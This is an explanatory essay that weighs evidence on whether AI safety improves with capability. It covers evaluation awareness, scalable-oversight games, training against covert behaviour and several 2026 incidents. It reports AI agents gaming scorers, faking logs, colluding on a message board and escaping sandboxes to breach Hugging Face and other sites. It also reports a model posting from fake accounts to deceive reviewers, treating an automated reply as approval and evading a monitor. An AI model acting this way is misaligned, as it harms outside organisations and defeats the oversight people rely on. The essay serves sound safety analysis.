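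| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising what is morally right | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Matching confidence to accuracy | Calibration error | 20.1% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
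| Avoiding unethical actions in a text adventure | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Tests of general ability correlate with each other at 67.5% on average. A safety test that correlates more strongly than that with general ability probably measures general ability rather than safety. Ren and colleagues found correlations this strong for about half of the safety tests they examined. They warn that a company could train a larger model, score higher on such tests and advertise the result as safety research, which they call "safetywashing".

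The results at the top of the table are encouraging, because faults that come from ignorance seem to shrink as models improve, even without separate safety work. But a model that knows what is right may not act on it. The more capable models were better at recognising a moral problem and also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of knowledge rise with capability while scores on tests of behaviour often do not, though they advise checking each test instead of relying on this distinction.

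The result in the bottom row is nearly inevitable, since a model that learns more biology will learn more dangerous biology unless someone prevents it. The jailbreak result is consistent with AISI's later finding that a model's capability is a poor predictor of its resistance to attack.

A small change in how researchers score a test can determine whether a property seems to improve with capability. Suppose one weather forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day and it rains on half the days. Another gives a 90% chance on some days, and it rains on 90% of them. Both are perfectly calibrated, because their stated confidence matches how often it rains. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The first forecaster gets 0.25 and the second gets 0.09, but the second scores better only because they are better informed.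 Among chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration alone had a 20.1% correlation.

The correlations are limited evidence about the future. The models date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than current ones. They also come from different companies, so a score may rise with capability partly because the companies with the best models do more safety training. A negative correlation doesn't rule out a remedy, because it reflects only what companies had done so far. Researchers have since reduced sycophancy by training against it, and AISI reported in April 2026 that even the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic the answer is.

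### Evaluation awareness

A model that can tell when it is being tested has *evaluation awareness*. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) examined whether this ability grows with model size, using 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters.

Chaudhary and colleagues used a simple probe to test whether a model's activations distinguish tests from ordinary use. From 203 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt suggesting a test and one suggesting ordinary use, they found the direction in the activations that best marked the difference. They then measured how well that direction separated 400 new prompts, half from tests and half from ordinary use. The score is the chance that the probe puts a randomly chosen test prompt and a randomly chosen ordinary one in the right order, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Scores rose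 with model size along a smooth curve, which they proposed using to forecast the behaviour of larger models.

An earlier study left out the Qwen family, whose scores for evaluation awareness did not rise with size, because its researchers suspected that these models had seen the test material in training. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, included Qwen and tested more sizes within each family. Two checks found no sign that the Qwen models had memorised the test. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the score rose from 0.711 for the smallest model to 0.792 at 3 billion parameters, then fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and was 0.730 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily from 0.756 at 2 billion to 0.586 at 27 billion.

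Asking the models directly gave no simple trend either. The smallest Gemma 2 model correctly classified 77% of the prompts as tests or ordinary use, while the largest got 50.7% right, no better than chance. In general, the probes detected more information about testing inside the models than the models expressed in their answers.

The two studies tested mostly different models, so both sets of measurements may be right, but the smooth curve does not hold for all models. Parameter count is also a poor measure of capability, since a newer model is often much more capable than an older one of the same size. A probe can show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

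The evidence from agents is more worrying. In April 2026 AISI reported on an open-source agent it had put in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off computing environment for running untrusted software. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who a human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. Recognising a test this way takes investigative skill, which developers are trying to improve for other reasons.

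### How awareness distorts other results

Evaluation awareness matters more than most faults because it can affect the measurement of all the others. Let a be the share of tests that a model recognises, g its failure rate in those tests, and f its failure rate in tests it takes for real use. Then:

measured failure rate = a × g + (1 − a) × f

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 20% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 8%. If its successor differs only in recognising 80% of tests, the measured rate drops to 2%. The successor looks four times safer, although its users face the same risk. A successor that misbehaved half as often when it did not recognise a test, and recognised 60% of tests, would also score 2%.

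Tests can also overstate the danger, because a model that knows it is in a simulation may break rules it would respect elsewhere, much as a law-abiding person might steal cars in a video game. Testers therefore can't correct for a model's awareness by assuming that the real rate of misbehaviour is higher than the measured one.

The same problem affects tests of dangerous skills, because a model could hide what it can do. It also affects comparisons between old and new models, and experiments on safety training, which may teach a model to recognise the tests rather than to behave well. A low failure rate is most convincing when testers can show that the model did not know it was being tested. They can look for signs of recognition in its written reasoning, but a model may not write down everything it recognises. They can also suppress the model's internal representation of "this is fictional"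 and see whether its behaviour gets worse. Anthropic's researchers did this with the Jacobian lens, and behaviour got worse in some models.

### GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks

In September 2026 AISI published a comparison of three successive OpenAI models. Transformer reports that AISI designed the test to re-create the events behind that summer's incidents, in which AI agents under evaluation attacked real organisations. AISI gave each model a difficult cybersecurity task inside a simulation and switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

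The misbehaviour of most interest was a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people's programs depend on. Nobody had asked for one, and the targets were outside the scope of the task. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the models completed such an attack this often:

| Model | Runs with a completed supply-chain attack |
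|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

Astra invented identities to deceive developers. When security reviewers correctly objected to its code, it posted comments from fake accounts arguing against them. AISI then rewrote the instructions to make clear that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

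Unlike the earlier models, Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. This is an improvement, and a human supervisor who said no might have stopped some of the attacks. In the experiment, an automatic reply told Astra to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval and went ahead without any human having agreed, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

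A completed attack requires both the willingness to try and the skill to succeed, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed. Suppose Sol and Astra both tried in 30% of runs, but Sol succeeded in about a fifth of its attempts and Astra in nearly all. The results would look like AISI's even though the models were equally willing. The difference in skill is large. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later test on a well-defended simulated company network, where Sol failed every time, while Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. AISI also saw other unsanctioned activity more often from Astra than from the older models, so skill may not fully explain the results.

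More capable models may do more harm because they are more inclined to misbehave, or because their attempts succeed more often. The difference matters little to the people whose software is attacked, since harm can grow with capability even if the tendency stays the same. It matters a good deal to developers, who would need to change the model's behaviour in the first case and might concentrate on containing it in the second.

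AISI says the main limitation of the experiment is that Astra may have attacked because it had noticed signs that it was in a simulation. After reading the records of the runs and comparing them with earlier incidents, AISI concluded only that the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such an attack.

In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Astra had a lower rate of serious misbehaviour than Sol in simulated coding work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for Astra, about one in every 1,600 tasks, and 73 for Sol, a difference too large to be due to chance. OpenAI also found Astra significantly more robust to prompt injection, and less likely to make unauthorised transactions or destroy data in realistic office settings. However, in one case Astra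 extracted a password-like credential and used it to read Slack messages, and in another it altered a script to get round a safeguard on live systems. It was also flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

These results don't contradict AISI's, because the tasks differ. A model can complete most coding tasks honestly, but AISI chose one so difficult that breaking the rules was a tempting way to finish it. A model can behave better on average yet misbehave more in situations where that helps it succeed, and an average over ordinary tasks will barely show the increase.

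Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, has a less charitable explanation for Astra's better scores. Transformer quotes him as saying that a fall in particular kinds of misbehaviour from a high rate to almost zero in one generation suggests "whack-a-mole". On this view, OpenAI trained away the behaviours it knew about and left the underlying drives alone. But the rates would also fall if OpenAI had fixed the common cause of those behaviours. Testing for a kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI had not trained against would distinguish the two explanations. AISI's simulation comes fairly close to such a test, and its result favours Greenblatt's explanation. AISI regards finding new kinds of failure, as opposed to re-creating old ones, as an urgent and unsolved problem.

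### Training against covert behaviour

In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an attempt to train models not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule or withholding information the user would want. The models learned written principles against such behaviour and practised reasoning about them before they acted. Covert behaviour became much rarer in tests but did not disappear. The trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and the researchers cautioned that this might account for some of the improvement.

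The formula above illustrates how much that could matter. Suppose (with invented numbers) that training cuts the measured rate of covert behaviour from 10% to 1%, while the share of tests the model recognises rises from 50% to 80%. If the model never misbehaves in a test it recognises, its rate in situations it does not recognise as tests has fallen from 20% to 5%. That is a fourfold reduction, while the measured rate fell tenfold.

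### Automated alignment researchers

Repairing one fault at a time takes researchers many rounds of proposing a method, training a model and checking the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do this work for ten known faults, including sycophancy, deception, power seeking, and giving in to jailbreaks and prompt injections.

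For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper. A separate AI monitor checked the code. The agent then trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour, and an evaluator scored the result on three to five public tests for that fault. The agents shared their results and tried again.

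For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the test results with a geometric mean, so that a poor result on any one test would sharply lower the overall score. A method that closed 81% of the gap on one test and 1% on another would have an ordinary average of 41% but a geometric mean of only 9%. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities and banned training data written by stronger models.

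The agents reduced all ten faults. The leading methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. An AI system also tried to provoke the fault in conversations of up to five turns with the repaired models, which did better than the originals in almost every case.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each designing a method. The researchers proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the best AI method beat the best human one for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was unfair because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the AI result was the best of about 150 attempts. The difference in cost may be more informative, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the human researchers received $150.

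This is strong evidence that safety work on known faults can speed up as AI improves. It supports the more hopeful version of the idea that progress will make AI safe, in which general capability helps because people use it to work on safety problems. That would still depend on human work, since people had to choose the faults, build the tests and keep the agents from cheating.

Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 records of the agents' work and excluded those cases. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Others built training data that imitated the test, or hid a forbidden step from the monitor. Even a low rate of cheating is a concern when the system picks the highest score out of many, because an undetected cheat would tend to be near the top.

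The problems in the experiment were also well suited to automation. Each fault had public tests, and training against only one test did not produce a repair that generalised. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is about problems without such tests. It warns that research on them may look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither humans nor AI systems detect. Developers would then be confident that their next model was safe when it was misaligned. Hidden objectives in a very capable model are a problem of this sort. The paper sets aside the danger that an AI system doing the research sabotages it, and the danger that nobody finds a solution, which people would at least notice.

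### Weaker overseers and stronger systems

If people can no longer judge what an AI system does, a weaker system they trust might supervise it for them. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well this works as the capability gap between the two systems widens. They modelled oversight as games between a Guard, which supervises, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it.

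Each model received separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini in each game, on the scale that chess players use. If d is Houdini's rating minus the Guard's, the Guard's chance of winning is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

With equal ratings the chance is 50%. If Houdini is 200 points ahead it is 24%, and at 400 points it is 9%.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, for which they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They expected a rating in a game to stay flat until a model is able to play at all, then rise in a straight line, and level off once play is perfect. A simple counting game followed this pattern. The four oversight games mostly showed the rising part, with slopes that differed a good deal:

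- In **Mafia**, a party game, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them. Both sides improved with general ability, and the villagers (the Guards) improved faster.
- In **Debate**, two models argue for opposite answers and a third judges. Better judges did better, but better debaters were no harder to judge.
- In **Backdoor Code**, Houdini hides a malicious function in a program and the Guard inspects it. Here Houdini gained more from general ability. More capable models wrote more backdoors that worked, but the working ones were no harder to spot.
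- In **Wargames**, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a company and another plays its monitor. The monitors improved with ability and the escaping AIs did not.

In three of the four games, general ability helped the overseer more than its opponent. This counts against the claim that oversight must get harder as AI improves, since a company can upgrade its overseers too. The difficulty comes from the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it supervises, because no trusted overseer is as capable as the strongest system.

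Engels and colleagues considered a chain of oversight in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the target model. Oversight is easier when the gap between models is smaller, but it has to succeed at every step.

In one example case, the target system is 500 points above the first Guard in general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in the game. The Guard has a 200-point advantage when the two sides have equal ability. In a single step, Houdini is therefore 300 points ahead (500 − 200), and the Guard wins 15% of the time. Adding an intermediate model halfway up creates two steps, with Houdini only 50 points ahead at each (250 − 200). The Guard then wins each step 43% of the time and both steps 18% of the time. With three steps, the Guard wins each step 55%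 of the time but all three 16% of the time, so two steps are best.

Keeping everything else the same and widening the gap gives these results:

| Gap in general ability | Chance with one step | Best number of steps | Chance that all steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 43% | 1 | 43% |
| 500 | 15% | 2 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 4 | 3.4% |
| 2,000 | 0.003% | 8 | 0.11% |

Chains help more as the gap grows, but they don't stop the decline. A bigger advantage for the overseer helps much more. With three steps and a gap of 500 points, the chance of successful oversight would rise from 18% to 79% if the game favoured the Guard by 600 points instead of 200. Engels and colleagues recommend designing oversight so that the overseer starts well ahead. This could mean letting it read the other system's activations, or giving the other system less power and information.

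With the slopes they measured in their own games, they estimated the overseer's chance of success at a gap of 400 points:

| Game | Chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The debate questions in the main experiment also came from *TruthfulQA*, on which more capable models do better anyway. A better judge may therefore have known more of the answers, which would not help it with questions beyond its knowledge.

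Oversight also has to keep working with each new system. If each attempt to supervise a new system had a 1% chance of failing permanently, and a company made one attempt a month, its chance of still being in control would fall to half after 69 months, or less than six years.

These percentages don't estimate the chance that a real AI system will escape, because the experimenters told the models to deceive, and playing an escaping AI in a story is much easier than escaping. The models in the study span only 274 points on Chatbot Arena, from Llama 3.2 3B to ChatGPT-4o, so the 400-point estimates and the longer chains in the worked example all extrapolate beyond the data. The most useful result is probably the comparison between games, which shows that the design of oversight can matter as much as the size of the gap.

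### From weaker models to superhuman ones

In experiments on oversight, a weak model stands in for people and a stronger one stands in for a superhuman system. Because the experimenters know the right answers, they can count how often the weak model is fooled and improve the method until this happens less often. When a system is better than every human at a task, nobody may know the right answers. Experiments can therefore show that a method works across a certain gap in capability, but they can't guarantee that anyone will notice if it fails at a larger one. Some tasks avoid this problem because their results are easy to check even when they are hard to produce, such as mathematical proofs that a computer can verify.

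Trends are also an uncertain guide because they can reverse or change abruptly. *TruthfulQA* scores fell with model size and then rose. Performance on AISI's company network went from complete failure to complete success between Sol and Astra, so the average failure rate of earlier models would have predicted the wrong result. A smooth trend in general ability can hide an abrupt change in what a model can do in one situation, and a single new ability, such as recognising tests, can change the meaning of all the other measurements.

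Experiments on weaker models are better at disproving sweeping claims. *Safetywashing* is good evidence against the claims that every risk shrinks as models improve and that none do. The automated researchers showed that dedicated work can quickly fix faults that have good tests. Leike's phrase about working "on easy mode" leaves open whether the same is true of faults without good tests.

Researchers could learn more from the next generation of models if, before training began, an outside group chose a dozen kinds of misbehaviour, kept half of them secret from the company, and published sealed predictions for all of them. If the secret kinds declined as much as those the company trained against, Greenblatt's suspicion would look wrong and the optimists would have better evidence than any they have now. If only the known kinds declined, a better average score would be little evidence about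 failures that nobody had yet thought to test. The comparison would still need a check for evaluation awareness, because a model that recognises tests in general could improve on both halves without becoming safer.

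## What deployed systems have shown

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data. Nobody had asked them to. This is the best documented of several incidents in 2026 in which agents acted on real organisations' systems without permission. Most of the agents in these incidents were still in testing or training and had not yet been released to customers.

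The two main accounts of the attack are OpenAI's own technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, sent two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days.

### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had succeeded. The instructions prohibited other methods. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block hacking in its products because it wanted to measure its models' maximum ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox that was supposed to cut it off from the internet and from the other agents.

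Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw gave no way to reach the flag, and 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests remain unsolved by any model. Agents given impossible tasks started looking for other ways to pass. They could all install software from a shared internal store, and one agent noticed that it could leave text there for others to read. Late on July 8, it posted a request for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

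The agents worked out within hours how ExploitGym generates its flags, which gave them the right answer to any task. But they had also read the published paper about the test and concluded that a second program would check the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. Instead, they spent the next few days trying to deceive the program they expected.

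The agents organised themselves. One agent with a large remaining budget gave out hundreds of assignments. Some agents tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, and others tried to falsify records or tamper with the scoring. "Recruiters" persuaded agents that were low on budget to run experiments that would probably ruin their own task but produce information for the rest. METR thinks that even a very long-running agent of similar ability could not have achieved some of the results alone. Tests that score agents one at a time would not measure what they can do as a group.

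### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents got onto the internet through a previously unknown weakness in the software store. On July 10 one of them found and shared working login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers return private data. That afternoon another agent ran its own commands there, and in under 13 hours the agents had administrator access to several groups of machines.

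About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but expected it to help the group find a way to cheat. At least one agent judged the plan malicious and stayed out.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied passwords and private data. They also altered one private repository and proposed the change for wider use, but it never reached a product.

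OpenAI did not knowingly stop the attack. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the attack's most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs but does not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13 and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

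The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected its data. OpenAI discovered its own role on July 20, while following up an alert about agents inside its infrastructure. Some of those agents ran on a different internal model. They had found keys that the earlier agents left behind and used them to regain administrator access.

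### What the agents wanted

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test, but METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Many of them were already confident that their task had no solution, and they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face that would reveal the scoring method.

The remedy depends on whether the agents were trying to get answers or to fool the scorer. OpenAI could make the first less likely by keeping answers out of reach. But if the agents were trying to fool the scorer, they were attacking the oversight itself, and a stricter scorer might have given them more reason to do so. About 7% of the records METR studied contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the fakes METR found were small trials, and the agents' reasoning was about deceiving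 the automatic scorer rather than people.

Neither account suggests that the agents were trying to damage Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who says the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious. This is reassuring about the agents' aims but less so about the outcome, because they broke into a company to get a test score they could have got without doing so.

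METR's conclusions about motive are provisional. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions in advance, and could remove confidential information from the report. The records were also far too long for three people to read, so METR had to give most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The copies made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. METR noticed no lies from them but is not confident that it would have caught any. METR says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time without AI help, so people were already relying on a model they could not fully trust to find out what that model had done.

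### Warnings since May

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. Its agents had been using the software store in similar ways for two months.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet through the store, partly by using tips from an earlier message board | An internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet use at around this time |
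| June 26 | Took administrator control of the store | Investigated an alert the next day, linked it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| July 4 | Sent the store so many requests that it failed | Took it offline, closed the known weaknesses and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again and built a new message board | Received an alert on July 19 |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several of these signs and failed to act on them. The company accepts that, in hindsight, some could have triggered an earlier response. The executives responsible for security incidents did not learn in time that the message board existed or what it meant.

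### Engineering faults and new abilities

Better engineering would very probably have prevented this attack. OpenAI could have removed the impossible tasks, isolated the software store or stopped the test on June 27. OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads the agents' chains of thought, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible because these agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, an alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody stopped the test after the alert in June. The monitor also depends on readable reasoning, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less revealing than Sol's.

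The attack also required abilities that earlier models lacked. The agents found weaknesses that the store's developer did not know about, combined them, and kept working for days. METR attributes about 95% of the agents involved to an unreleased research model and about 5% to Sol. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to Sol but trained for persistence and for working with other agents. This suggests that the type of training may matter more than size, but the evidence is inconclusive because OpenAI did not publish how many agents of each kind it launched.

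Persistence is commercially valuable because customers want agents that finish long jobs, but training for it can go wrong when a task is faulty. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make the post's "updated" time show a particular value, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time directly, and the training algorithm rewarded it for succeeding. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one training run that contributed to the research model. Serious unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply.

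OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board when their tasks were harder and when they had more room to reason. This may be partly because an agent that works longer has more time to come across the board. Even so, giving the same model a longer and harder job gives it more opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but says that the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every problem has a legitimate solution.

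Engineers can repair the gaps that these agents used, as OpenAI says it is doing. Unlike a strengthened boiler, though, the repaired system will need further repairs, because the next model will search the new barriers for gaps more skillfully.

### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic's cases look more like ordinary engineering faults. Between July and September it disclosed four incidents in which its models were taking hacking tests that had a live internet connection by mistake, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*:

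- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered a third party's system and read a user's personal information, after its attempts to abort had failed.
- Claude Opus 4.7 confused a real business with a fictional target of a similar name, downloaded its users' data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before backing off.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, which real systems then installed.

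Checking the network connection could have prevented all four incidents. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* points out that testers had told some models they were in a simulation while the internet was open to them. A model can then do real damage while following its instructions. Capability still mattered, because this kind of mistake does more damage as models improve. A model from 2023, which failed most apprentice-level hacking tasks, would probably have done little with the same connection.

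In October, the research company Trajectory Labs lost control of an experiment with agents that it says ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* ("Gemini AI agents got round defences and attacked a real website") describes the incident. The company asked the agents for the official answers to nonexistent problems supposedly from FrontierMath, a mathematics test owned by Epoch AI, and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. On October 20, about 40 agents began searching Epoch's live website for administrators' passwords and private test records. They posed as Epoch staff and attempted an SQL injection.

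Trajectory Labs could have avoided this by keeping the agents offline and leaving out the order never to stop. It is more worrying that when the company tried to contain the agents by moving the experiment to a local copy of the website, some recognised the copy, found the address of the real server and reconnected to it. Recognising the copy takes the same kind of skill as recognising a test. Epoch could not independently confirm which model was involved.

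KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta has also said its AI systems hacked into places they should not have. Hindustan Times reports that AISI recorded 19 actions in which models tried to manipulate people to get particular results, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by Sol. Problems of this kind therefore affect more than one company's systems, although companies differ in how much they have published.

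In September another OpenAI agent reached the internet, this time from a training sandbox. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that the agent ran for two and a half hours before the company stopped it. In July, 11 days had passed between the agents' first access to the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI responded much faster in September, but the barrier had failed again, a month after the company published its plan to strengthen such barriers. Some of the new measures may not have been in place yet.

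The most recent case may be the most instructive for anyone who expects safety training to solve the problem. On November 18, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, and no harm resulted. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist prompt injection. If so, training against one security risk created another. Stronger restrictions around the agent could have contained the scripts but would not have removed their cause.

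### The California lawsuit

On November 16 California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had failed to protect the public from its agents. The state says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) reports the claim that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 28 of these incidents. The complaint lists city, state and federal agencies, schools and small businesses among the victims. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the complaint also describes unauthorised access to foreign government databases holding sensitive health information.

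These are one side's allegations, and according to accounts of the filing, no court has tested them. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. California says OpenAI has provided little other information, so outsiders cannot yet tell how many of the incidents involved new abilities and how many came from an open connection or an exposed password.

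### Pauses in training

OpenAI stopped all training of the research model, and of models derived from it, on July 25. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that the company paused training of its most capable models in late September, the second such pause since July. A pause is better evidence than a statement of concern because it delays the company in a race with competitors. It shows that people with access to the full records thought the risk serious enough to justify the delay.

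The decision to pause training also counts against the idea that companies can fix such problems as they go along. A company that trusted its barriers could have repaired the fault while training continued. The second pause came only two months after the first, which suggests that the first repairs were incomplete. But companies that are willing to stop have more chances to learn from failures while those failures are survivable.

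Other institutions have responded more slowly. Several US banks are reportedly restricting what their own agents can access and reviewing how to shut them down, the kind of protection Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Fifteen American states have demanded more openness from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Major AI companies have signed a non-binding agreement, organised by the White House, on responsible development.

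### Two readings of the record

Optimists can point out that the system worked, if untidily. The failures came to light, the companies published them, often in great technical detail, and engineers closed the gaps. The harm was small compared with what a hostile government could do with the same access. In TechRadar, a manager at the security company Forescout stresses that the weaknesses appeared in tests before criminals could use similar techniques widely. Forescout sells protection against such attacks, but his argument does not depend on that.

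The agents also lacked the protections that customers' agents have, like the cars tested without seatbelts in Hanania's comparison. OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software of its commercial products, and found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It also tried its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions, on records from the attack. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. These are the company's own preliminary results, obtained after it knew what to look for, but the reduction could be much smaller than a hundredfold and still be substantial.

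Critics answer that the failures reached real organisations and that the people responsible found out late. The victim was the first to discover the Hugging Face attack. Epoch noticed the October agents on its own website. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, so an incident with an early version had probably gone undisclosed for at least five months. KPBS adds that OpenAI admitted not monitoring its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

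Stuart Russell told a conference in November that these incidents were already significant losses of control. He said they had so far happened in cyberspace but could easily happen in financial markets. He asked when somebody should have known that the agents had escaped. For the Hugging Face attack, the answer is fairly clearly June 27, when staff traced suspicious activity to the test and let the test continue.

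The critics are right about detection, which is the weakest part of the optimists' case. In July, detection depended partly on the agents leaving obvious traces. The limited harm is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it was due in part to the agents' modest aim and to an unexplained event that ended many of their runs. OpenAI cannot count on either next time. But the optimists are right that most of the known gaps were ordinary. Engineers know how to fix unmonitored tests, shared passwords and open connections, and doing so would have prevented most of the known harm.

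### What the counts leave out

Published counts of incidents differ enormously, mainly because people count different things. The attack on Hugging Face could be counted as one incident, 700 agents that misbehaved or many thousands of unauthorised actions. California counts more than 80 incidents at OpenAI. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation that tracks reported cases, counted about 340 in the 30 days to August 7, or 11.3 a day. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes, according to an Axios report that Parekh quotes.

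Even a consistent count would be hard to interpret, because the number of reported incidents depends on three things:

reported incidents = agent runs × failure rate × share found and disclosed

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company runs a million agents in one year, 100 of them misbehave seriously, and it finds and discloses 20% of the cases. It reports 20 incidents. The next year it runs three million agents, the failure rate halves, and better monitoring raises the share it finds and discloses to 80%. Now 150 agents misbehave and it reports 120 incidents. Reported incidents have risen sixfold, although actual incidents have risen by only 50% and each agent is half as likely to misbehave.

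Companies rarely publish the first of these quantities, and nobody knows the last. OpenAI removed the exact number of agents in the July test from METR's report. The total for OpenAI rose from 28 to more than 80 because of a legal investigation, without any new failures. The Hugging Face attack became news during the Centre's record month, when the daily figure was only about 8% above the previous peak in March. Extra attention could easily account for the increase.

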